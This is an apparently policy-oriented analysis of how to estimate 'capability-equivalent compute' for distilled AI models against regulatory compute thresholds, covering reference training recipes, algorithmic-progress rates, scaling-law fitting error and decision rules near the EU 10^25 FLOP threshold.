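R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored higher than every model in the Qwen reference series on both AIME and GPQA Diamond. Its C_eq is therefore above 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute of the largest reference run. But the student shares that run's base model, so its own compute is also about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the only firm result is that the ratio of C_eq to its own compute is above 1. Extending the AIME line would give a C_eq of about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate may be right, but it can't be checked yet because nobody has trained a Qwen model without a teacher anywhere near that scale.

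A lower bound can also be misleadingly high if it comes from a single benchmark. R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on AIME, while GPT-4o scored 9.3. If the reference recipe has no reasoning training and its largest run resembles GPT-4o, the student's C_eq on AIME is higher than GPT-4o's training compute. OpenAI has not published that figure, but if it were 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a model small enough to run on a phone would exceed the EU threshold. On GPQA Diamond, the same student scored 33.8 percent and GPT-4o 49.9, which would put the student's C_eq below GPT-4o's training compute.

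Much of that AIME gap comes from reasoning training, which needs no teacher. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The score on the hardest level of MATH rose from 50 to 95 percent, partly because o1 also took longer on each answer. Epoch AI expects that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. If the models in a reference series have no reasoning training, extending the series to find a match would therefore take a lot of compute, and there may be no match.

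Small reference models can also fail where larger ones succeed. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a sparse 16-billion-parameter model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME, though its larger models did. A 7-billion-parameter student may therefore have no from-scratch equivalent of its own size but still have one at 32 billion parameters or more. A regulator should look for a match among larger models before recording only a lower bound.

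Lower bounds also complicate averages across tests. If one of five figures is "above 3.5 × 10^24", using 3.5 × 10^24 in the average gives only a lower bound for the average, so the regulator has to report the final result as "above" that value. Leaving the test out would be worse, because it would remove the skill on which the student is strongest.

A regulator applying a legal threshold doesn't need to know how far a student's C_eq exceeds it, so a lower bound is enough if the reference series reaches the threshold. A single well-planned model trained from scratch with 10^25 FLOP, including reasoning training, would cost about $10 million at the prices used earlier. Any student that clearly beat this model on the chosen measure would have a C_eq above the EU threshold.

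## How the reference recipe changes the result

A student's C_eq can change several-fold depending on whose training methods the from-scratch comparison model follows. For the same AIME score, R1's 14-billion-parameter student had an equivalence ratio of more than 20 against a Qwen recipe but about 2.7 against DeepSeek's own architecture.

The recipe's date can matter as much as its developer. Suppose that a student matches a model trained from scratch with 4 × 10^24 FLOP under this year's recipe, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. If training efficiency triples every year, last year's recipe needs three times as much compute for the same performance:

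3 × (4 × 10^24) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A recipe from two years ago gives the same student a value of 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The outcome for this student depends on whether efficiency improves by more than a factor of 2.5 a year, and researchers' estimates fall on both sides of that figure.

### What a recipe has to fix

Two sets of experiments show how much the parts of a recipe matter. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without various improvements and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using the combinations of seven public model recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Neither covers post-training, for which Epoch AI's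 *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimate based on early reasoning models.

| Part of the recipe | What the rule has to state | Measured effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Type of network, and how many parameters it uses per token | About 77-fold at 2017 compute levels for replacing LSTMs with Transformers; about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts (Gundlach and colleagues) |
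| Data and filtering | Named dataset, version and filters | 12-fold between 2019 and 2025 (Patel and Han) |
| Tokens per parameter | Ratio at each level of compute | 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| Optimiser | Training algorithm, learning rate, batch size and amount of tuning | Less than 2-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| Post-training | Method, practice problems and compute | About 10-fold on some reasoning tests (Epoch AI) |
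| Date | Last day on which a method or dataset could enter the recipe | Disputed |

The Transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models, and the LSTM is the older design it replaced. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the figure for it comes from earlier literature. The 3.7-fold gain came from correcting an early rule, named after Kaplan, under which large models were trained on too little text. The calculation of that gain assumes developers followed the old rule.

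The effect of the training dataset depends on the test. Training on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, which contains only web pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han think this is because papers and code help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might well reverse the order, so a regulator should choose the dataset and the performance measure together.

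The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, has a modest effect when the optimiser is well tuned. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer using SGD, a simple optimiser, with a batch size above 128. But other researchers have nearly closed the gap between SGD and better optimisers by finding the right settings. Different laboratories could therefore produce very different reference curves from a recipe that names an optimiser but not the amount of tuning.

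The recipe also has to specify post-training and include its compute in the total. For example, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says that Anthropic included reinforcement learning in its public statement that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

A regulator cannot work out how good a whole recipe is by multiplying the gains from its parts, so somebody has to train a model with the complete recipe. The separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. In Patel and Han's experiments, gains of 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from model recipes multiply to 44-fold, but the joint gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over six years.

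### How fast recipes improve

The three-fold annual figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating performance to model size, data and release date, and attributed to better methods the improvement that size and data could not explain. Over the whole period this came to about 22,000-fold. According to Epoch AI, the 95 percent interval ran from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year after later data were added, so even with this standard estimate, the true rate could be above or below 2.5-fold.

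The method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date, which is plainly false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by a factor of about ten.

The dispute in 2026 has been about a slightly different quantity, the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. To measure how fast it falls, researchers choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. Aaron Scher's analysis gave a median reduction of 16-fold a year, and Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. The benchmark paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues gave 6-fold with its main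 method and 20-fold with an alternative. Anson Ho, who collected these figures for Epoch AI, guesses about 10-fold for all of training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

Trend lines fitted to so few models are very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The difference probably reflects how inefficiently xAI trained Grok 4 more than it reflects a month of progress.

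*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) makes the sceptical case. It estimates that the core learning method, apart from the Transformer itself, has probably improved less than 10-fold in total since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. It attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, distillation and one-time changes. As a check, it uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 seven years later for about a 600th of the training cost. It suggests a plausible split of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from better use of the hardware, 5-fold from learning methods and 8-fold from data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to Patel and Han's figure. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, likewise argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that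 compute does not explain.

The table applies each central estimate to the student with a C_eq of 4 × 10^24 under this year's recipe.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | C_eq under last year's recipe (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning methods since 2018 | 1.3 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, 2019–2025, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
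| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations, 2012–2023, as compute grew | 2.1 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, measured on benchmarks | 6 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Ho's own guess | All training | 10 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Scher's guess | Compute to reach an existing capability | 20 | 8 × 10^25 |

The highest of these figures puts the student at eight times the EU threshold and close to the US threshold of 10^26. At the top of Scher's interval, the figure would be 8 × 10^26.

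Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. The low figures leave out reasoning training, and Patel and Han's models were tiny. The high figures include more of what happens after pre-training, and they may include distillation. Databases usually record only a distilled model's own compute, so the teacher's contribution looks like a gain in efficiency, as Epoch AI notes. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress, so distillation cannot be the whole explanation.

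For C_eq, the conversion from this year's recipe to last year's should reflect only improvements in from-scratch training. Including gains from distillation is a serious flaw, because it makes last year's recipe look less efficient than it was and so overstates the student's C_eq.

Other fast-moving figures are even less suitable. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but this is the cost of running models, not training them.

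The rate may also be rising. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. If the doubling applied to training efficiency, a three-fold annual gain would become nine-fold, and a year-old recipe would be far more out of date than before.

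### Why no single multiplier works

All these annual rates assume that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that this assumption is false for some of the most important improvements. In their experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimated that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. That move and the correction to the ratio of tokens to parameters together account for 88 percent of their total gain of 3,360-fold on a logarithmic scale.

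The reason is that the two loss curves have different slopes. Suppose an old and a new recipe have the same irreducible loss, E:

L_old = E + K_old × C^(−γ_old)

L_new = E + K_new × C^(−γ_new)

Setting the losses equal gives the old-recipe compute that matches a new-recipe run:

C_old = (K_old / K_new)^(1/γ_old) × C_new^(γ_new/γ_old)

If the exponents are equal, C_old is a fixed multiple of C_new. If the new recipe has the steeper curve, the multiple grows with compute.

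In a hypothetical example, the new recipe's exponent is 1.2 times the old one's, and a regulator finds a three-fold gain in small test runs at 10^23 FLOP. The student's C_eq is 4 × 10^24 FLOP under the new recipe, so applying the three-fold factor gives 1.2 × 10^25 under the old one. But the student's equivalent run is 40 times larger than the test runs, so the true factor is 3 × 40^0.2, or about 6.3, and its C_eq under the old recipe is about 2.5 × 10^25. The regulator's estimate would be too low by a factor of about two, even though the test runs were accurate.

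*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a similar example from a company's point of view, also with invented numbers. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 matches what the company's 2025 methods would have achieved with 10^26, a gain of about 3.3-fold. With only 10^25 FLOP, the 2026 methods match a 2025 run of 2.5 × 10^25, so a gain of 2.5-fold is equally correct for the same pair of recipes.

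*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to use them. A small reference run would then gain nothing from a new method, even if a large run gained a lot. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a milder version. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed 3.5-fold in a model with 165 million parameters, while changes such as the Transformer reduced it 10- to 50-fold or more, but only in large runs.

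Some gains may instead shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters most for small models, which have little room for useless text, and that a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. So the best recipe for small models may not be the right reference at 10^25 FLOP.

The evidence for growing gains is also limited. The Transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the researchers had to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude to get their figures for 2023. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap with the Transformers. It still seems unwise to write any annual factor into a rule. A regulator that wants a student's C_eq under two recipes should fit a reference curve for each and find the compute at which each curve reaches the student's performance.

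### A frozen recipe or an updated one

If the regulator freezes the reference recipe, the performance that corresponds to 10^25 FLOP never changes. The words "in 2024" in SB 1047 would have had this effect. A regulator that updates the recipe every year instead compares each student with what from-scratch training can achieve when the student comes out.

The table shows how the two diverge if the rule starts with the 2026 recipe and from-scratch training becomes three times more efficient each year. It does not include the effects of scale.

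| Year | Frozen: smallest up-to-date from-scratch run above the threshold (FLOP) | Updated: 2026-recipe compute that matches the threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

The case for freezing the recipe is that a model capable of helping someone build a weapon in 2026 will be no less capable in 2029. A frozen recipe also lets developers learn the standard once and the regulator pay for the reference series once.

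But a frozen recipe raises the C_eq of every efficient model, distilled or not. By 2029, the threshold would cover from-scratch runs that cost about $370,000 at the prices used earlier. If efficiency improved ten-fold each year, the actual training compute needed to reach the threshold would fall within two years to 10^23 FLOP, the level from which the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose. A rule meant for distillation would then cover nearly all general-purpose models. New students would also increasingly outperform the largest model in the frozen series, so the regulator could only put a lower bound on their C_eq.

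With an updated recipe, the equivalence ratio stays close to 1 for an ordinary model trained from scratch with the best balance of data and model size. A much higher ratio then suggests that the model was trained with a teacher, or with methods well ahead of the reference. An updated recipe also treats the student's developer like a competitor who trains from scratch this year and counts actual operations.

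The drawback is that the capability needed to reach the threshold rises over time. By 2029, a student could match a model that would take 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP to train today and still be at the threshold. Ordinary compute thresholds already have this effect, because models trained from scratch become more capable for the same number of operations. Lawmakers who object can lower the threshold. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Anthropic proposed in June cutting the compute threshold for large developers to a tenth of its current level.

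An annual update also makes C_eq drop abruptly. With three-fold gains, the student in the opening example would have a C_eq of 1.2 × 10^25 on 31 December and 4 × 10^24 the next day. A regulator could avoid the sudden drop by moving gradually from one reference curve to the next, which would reduce C_eq by about 9 percent a month. It should also fix each model's C_eq at release, because otherwise later updates to the reference curve could move a regulated model out of the class.

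A regulator can update the reference recipe only with methods it knows about. METR had unusually deep access when it examined Anthropic's progress, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The yearly reference would therefore probably have to be the best public recipe, and a leading company's from-scratch models could have ratios well above 1 against it.

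The updated recipe still seems better for a rule about distillation. It lets lawmakers openly debate how much capability society should allow without extra duties when they set the threshold. If the purpose is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, a frozen recipe is the more honest choice, but then the rule should not single out distilled models.

### What still counts as from scratch

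Both kinds of recipe work only if somebody can still train a model without a teacher, but even fully open recipes may rely on one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and that its pipeline included distillation. If a regulator used this pipeline as its from-scratch reference, the baseline would itself include distillation.

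The reference recipe could forbid model outputs and use only text from before they became common, as Busbridge and colleagues did with web pages from 2019. This gives the cleanest measure of what teachers contribute. The data need not be poor, because most of the datasets behind Patel and Han's 12-fold gain are better selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and did not require synthetic text. But the best filters are often models, so the rule would have to state whether models may select the training text even though they may not write it.

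Old datasets can also be too small. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 10^25 FLOP run needs about 5.8 trillion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so the run would have to repeat it more than 600 times. A larger archive of old text would avoid the repetition, but the reference model would know nothing about recent events or software, so students would have an undeserved advantage on tests of current knowledge.

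Allowing synthetic data in the reference recipe brings it closer to what developers do. The resulting ratio measures how much more a student gained from its teacher than an ordinary model gains from the model outputs in its training data. But if the recipe may use any teacher in any way, the student's own training method qualifies, and its equivalence ratio is 1 by definition. The regulator would therefore have to name the permitted teacher and limit how much text it supplies. The reference curve would also become unreliable near that teacher's level, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability but does not by itself make higher capabilities reachable.

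The third option is to tie the recipe to a public dataset with a fixed version and date. The dataset will contain some model output, but every reference run will train on the same output, and anyone can repeat the training. Nobody has to prove who wrote each page. The main drawback is that each new version is likely to contain more model text than the last, which could lower every student's C_eq even if training methods did not change.

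A regulator can measure that drift by training the same model recipe on the old and new datasets, as Patel and Han did, but this doesn't separate the effect of model text from that of better filtering. The closest workable approximation to training from scratch is probably to use a dated public dataset, without text that the regulator deliberately generated, and reinforcement learning on problems that software can check. This excludes a deliberately chosen teacher model, though the web still contains some text written by models.

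## How large the error is and how to decide near a threshold

An estimate of capability-equivalent compute near 10^25 FLOP can easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and by more if the regulator has to extrapolate far beyond its largest reference run. By comparison, the EU accepts an error of 30 percent when a developer counts its own training compute. Many student models will have an estimated range that includes the threshold, so a rule based on C_eq has to specify what happens to those models.

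### Why small errors in loss become large errors in compute

On the corrected Chinchilla curve, a well-proportioned model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 1.960 nats per token, and one trained with 10^25 FLOP has a loss of 1.912. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 2.4 percent. A regulator who estimates C_eq uses the same curve to infer compute from loss, so a 2.4 percent difference in loss changes the estimate tenfold.

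Let R be the student's reducible loss, L − E. Since C_eq = (K/R)^(1/γ), small errors follow a simple rule:

relative error in C_eq ≈ relative error in R / γ

With γ at 0.178, a relative error in R produces a relative error 5.6 times as large in C_eq. At 10^25 FLOP, R is 0.0945 nats, so a measurement error of 0.01 nats is 10.6 percent of R and changes C_eq by roughly 59 percent. This rule is only approximate for errors this large. Solving the formula exactly gives a C_eq of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP if the measured loss is 0.01 nats too low and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP if it is 0.01 nats too high, so C_eq is off by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction.

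The same error matters more at higher compute, because less reducible loss is left.

| True C_eq (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats) | Effect of a 0.01-nat error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.215 | Factor of 1.3 |
| 10^24 | 0.143 | Factor of 1.5 |
| 10^25 | 0.095 | Factor of 1.8 |
| 10^26 | 0.063 | Factor of 2.4 |

Only the difference L − E enters the formula, so an error in the irreducible loss E has the same effect as an equal error in L with the opposite sign. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03 nats. If E were 0.03 higher and the other constants stayed the same, a student's capability-equivalent compute would rise from 10^25 to 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If E were 0.03 lower, it would fall to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

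Those two figures exaggerate the problem, because refitting the curve with a different E also changes the exponent. If the refitted curve keeps its height and slope at 10^21 FLOP, which is inside the range of the Chinchilla runs, the estimates are 3.0 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^24, so the error is a factor of two to three.

A regulator can reduce the noise in one student's loss by testing that student on more text. An error in E is harder to deal with because it moves every student's estimate in the same direction, and further testing of students will not reveal it.

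### The same calculation for a benchmark index

Converting the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compute requires the number of points that a model family gains when compute rises tenfold. Ho and colleagues estimated this from three generations of Llama models, using four models from each, and assumed that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. On the index's public scale, their average slope comes to about 9.2 points for each tenfold increase, so

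factor of error in C_eq = 10^(error in points / 9.2)

An error of one point therefore changes C_eq by 28 percent. The slope is also uncertain. It was about 11 points for Llama 2 but only 6.6 for Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The table shows a hypothetical student with a central estimate of exactly 10^25 FLOP, using the uncertainty in Epoch AI's published scores for two real models. Gemma 3 27B's interval extends from 10.6 points below its score to 2.6 points above it, and o3's extends from 2.9 points below to 2.1 points above.

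| Points per tenfold compute | C_eq range with Gemma's interval (FLOP) | C_eq range with o3's interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 (Llama 3.1) | 2.4 × 10^23 to 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 9.2 (average) | 7.0 × 10^23 to 1.9 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 11.0 (Llama 2) | 1.1 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 |

With o3's interval, the index is about as precise as a loss measurement with an error of 0.01 nats. With Gemma's interval, it is nearly useless for deciding near a threshold, because the range at the average slope spans a factor of 27. Running more benchmarks would narrow the interval, and it costs far less than training a model.

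The reference models' scores have intervals too. Llama 3.1 70B and 405B are only 2.7 points apart, while each has an interval more than 13 points wide. The gap between them may be known more precisely than either score, because both models were scored on many of the same tests and probably share some of the uncertainty. Still, the average slope would put them about 7 points apart. A regulator who drew a line through only these two models would get a very flat line and very large errors in C_eq.

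Epoch AI fits the index to all models at once, so new results can also slightly change the published score of a model that nobody has retested. A rule would have to use one fixed version of the index for each decision. Otherwise, a student near the threshold could cross it without having changed.

### Where the error comes from

The table separates five sources of error and gives an example of each. The examples for noise and saturation are invented.

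| Source | Example | Effect on C_eq | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | A student scores 60 percent on 200 questions; one standard error | Factor of 1.9 | More questions or text |
| Fitted constants | Irreducible loss wrong by 0.03 nats, curve refitted | Factor of 2.1 to 3.0 | More reference runs over a wider range |
| Form of the curve | A different formula fitted to the same runs | No general figure | Testing several formulas on runs left out of the fit |
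| Extrapolation | Equally good fits, 300 times beyond the largest run | Factor of 14 to 146 between extremes | A reference run near the threshold |
| Saturation | A 2-point error at a score of 95 percent | Up to a factor of 3.8 | Harder tests |

The noise example uses the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), which gives 3.5 percentage points. At the rate used earlier for GPQA Diamond, 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, this error equals a factor of 10^(3.5/12), or 1.9, in compute. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. The reference models are noisy too, because researchers usually train each one from a single random starting point. *Ambiguous Fits* points out that standard practice, including its own analysis, ignores this noise.

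The fitted constants can greatly change C_eq, as the Chinchilla data show. The original developers' unrounded constants give an irreducible loss of 1.6934, compared with 1.8172 in the corrected fit. A student with a loss of 1.912 has a C_eq of 10^25 FLOP under the corrected fit but only 7 × 10^23 under the original. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the two fits do not look strikingly different on a plot of the errors, although a statistical test clearly supports the corrected one. A regulator could easily have accepted the faulty fit and underestimated the C_eq of every student near the threshold by a factor of 14.

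Readers could not have told from the original error bars that the fit was wrong. The Chinchilla paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the developers had probably made fewer than 500. The same software fault that spoiled the fit also made the interval too narrow.

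*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* is more reassuring, since it finds that the advice on dividing compute between model size and data holds up when researchers perturb the analysis in various ways. That result only partly carries over to C_eq, because C_eq near a threshold depends heavily on the irreducible loss, which doesn't affect the best division of compute. That division depends on how the size and data terms compare.

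*Skaling* (2026) compares two formulas for the curve, the Chinchilla formula and a new one, on the same sets of training runs. On one reduced set, the error in the farthest predictions was 9.82 with the Chinchilla formula and 1.57 with the new one. On the full set the errors were almost equal, at 2.46 and 2.32, and an adjusted version of the Chinchilla formula did best, at 0.79. The original Chinchilla formula and the new one both fitted the full set almost perfectly, with R² above 0.99. A regulator therefore can't tell from a good fit which formula to trust beyond the data, and the answer may depend on which runs the regulator has.

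These choices are also badly documented. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that they differ in formula, training setup and fitting method, which can lead to significantly different conclusions. Many omit details needed to reproduce the work. A regulator could reasonably require the survey's reporting checklist for any curve with legal consequences, though the survey acknowledges that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

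In the saturation example, the benchmark follows the S-shaped curve of the index with a slope of 0.1. At a score of 50 percent, two extra points add 0.8 to the student's ability and 22 percent to its C_eq. At 95 percent, they add 5.3 to its ability and multiply its C_eq by 3.8. At 98 percent, they give a perfect score, which corresponds to no finite C_eq. Epoch AI handles a similar problem in its single-domain indices by requiring a model to score between 5 and 95 percent on at least two benchmarks. A rule based on C_eq could include the same requirement.

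Separate errors multiply, but they partly cancel if they are independent. They are usually combined by taking the logarithm of each factor, adding the squares and taking the square root, which gives the logarithm of the combined factor. A factor of 1.8 from measuring the student's loss and a factor of 2.5 from the fitted constants then combine to a factor of 3.0. If both are standard errors, the 90 percent interval extends by a factor of about six on either side. Disagreement over the reference recipe adds to this range, but it is better treated as a choice to be made in writing the rule than as an error.

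### Extrapolating beyond the largest run

*Ambiguous Fits* tests how far apart two curves can be when both fit the data equally well. It fits the standard five-constant formula to four published series of models in the usual way. It then searches for other sets of constants that fit at least as well, and compares their predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest run.

With the standard procedure, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the highest and lowest curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series. The search could have missed more extreme curves, so the true ranges are at least this wide. Even with a factor of 14, an estimate halfway between the extremes on a log scale could be wrong by a factor of nearly four in either direction.

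Extrapolating by a factor of 300 would not be unusual for a regulator. The largest run in each of the four series used between 3.6 × 10^20 and 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Only the largest of these is within a factor of 300 of the EU threshold, and the Chinchilla runs in the data used less than 1/3,000 of the threshold compute.

Part of the spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the lowest achievable, so many other curves could fit the data equally well. But better optimisation doesn't remove the ambiguity. In an artificial example, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. The data for that example came from a curve with a bend, designed to make the fit ambiguous, so 75 is not an estimate of the typical difference.

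Real forecasts can be much more accurate than these ranges suggest. The largest run in Delphi, one of the four series, came within 0.2 percent of the team's forecast. At a loss of 1.912, that is about 0.004 nats, which would change a C_eq of 10^25 by roughly a quarter. The team's average error of 0.018 nats would change it by about a factor of three. The range of equally good curves includes many unlikely ones, and a careful team can do better by checking its method on runs it has left out. But a regulator can't know in advance that it has been careful enough, so it should publish the range along with the estimate.

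*Ambiguous Fits* also gives a method for calculating that range with a mathematical guarantee. The program divides all possible values of the constants into boxes, works out the best fit each box could contain, and discards the boxes where even that fit would be too poor. Finding each end of the range took less than a minute for a formula with three constants, but exceeded the researchers' computing budget for one with five. This favours a reference series in which every model has the best ratio of data to size, because the curve then needs only three constants, E, K and γ.

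The most effective remedy is to shorten the extrapolation. A regulator with a limited budget can also choose its runs more carefully. *Ambiguous Fits* describes a 2026 method that picks each new run by how much it is expected to narrow the prediction relative to the run's cost.

### Tests that do not follow a curve

The error estimates so far assume that performance follows a smooth curve. Lourie and colleagues checked this for 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which trained models of various sizes on several collections of text. They plotted each task's score against the models' loss and sorted the results by shape. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to fit, or showed no trend.

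These shapes cause different problems for C_eq. If scores rise and then fall, several amounts of compute can match the student's score, and C_eq is defined as the smallest. If there is no trend, the score can't be used to estimate compute. A sudden jump is less serious, because a regulator can still fit an S-shaped curve if it has reference models on both sides of the jump. The 39 percent is therefore a low estimate of the share of tasks that could be usable, but a fair estimate of the share that a regulator could extrapolate from small models.

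Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4's web pages. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. Small changes to the test also affected the results. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

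Most of the evidence for this result comes from only two research projects. Lourie and colleagues say the result describes current practice, which better methods may improve on. They also examined single tasks, not pooled results.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) suggests that scores are so hard to predict because a final score depends on the test itself and on several stages of training, so tuning problems at every stage affect it. Better-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it. The paper also describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss does track ability when the pre-training data stay the same, even if the size, architecture or tokenizer changes.

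That helps with a purpose-trained reference series, which uses the same data throughout, but much less with the student, which by definition has learned from different data. The reference models should therefore be consistent with each other, but a regulator could still misjudge where the student falls among them.

### The tolerance for a direct count

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets the margin for a direct count at "30% of the reported estimate". The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training ends. Developers must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

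The annex does not tell a developer whose range includes the threshold to use the upper figure, so in practice the central estimate decides.

For an estimate of C_eq at 10^25 FLOP to be accurate to within 30 percent, the combined error in the student's loss and the irreducible loss could be no more than about 0.004 to 0.006 nats. The standard error of the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla fit is at least five times larger. On the ECI, the error would have to stay within about one point, and even o3's interval is five points wide. The Delphi team's best forecast would be just accurate enough, but its average forecast would not.

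Under a 30 percent margin, it is uncertain whether a model crosses the threshold if its reported figure is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If C_eq is accurate to within a factor of three, the uncertain range is 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, which is about three and a half times as wide on a logarithmic scale. A developer can also narrow the uncertainty in a direct count by checking its own records, but C_eq describes a hypothetical from-scratch run for which there are no records.

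Legislators could accept the larger error because a direct count, though very precise, measures the wrong quantity. For the hypothetical student, the direct count is too low by a factor of 15, so an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of three is still much closer. But a developer cannot plan around an estimate this uncertain, so a legislature should not replace training compute with C_eq without changing other parts of the law.

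### Rules for an estimate that spans the threshold

Suppose the regulator has improved its reference series enough for the 90 percent interval to extend by a factor of three on either side of the central estimate. The hypothetical student, with a central estimate of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, then has an interval from 6 × 10^24 to 5.4 × 10^25. The full duties apply if the rule uses the central estimate or the upper bound, and none apply if it uses the lower bound.

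The interval includes both 7 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. If the student's true C_eq is the lower value, the central and upper-bound rules wrongly cover the student, and if it is the higher value, the lower-bound rule wrongly excludes it.

The next table shows how often each rule would cover students whose true values are known, assuming that errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale.

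| True C_eq (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Lower-bound rule | Central-estimate rule | Upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | No | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| 5 × 10^24 | No | Under 1% | 15% | 73% |
| 2 × 10^25 | Yes | 27% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 5 × 10^25 | Yes | 78% | 99% | Over 99% |

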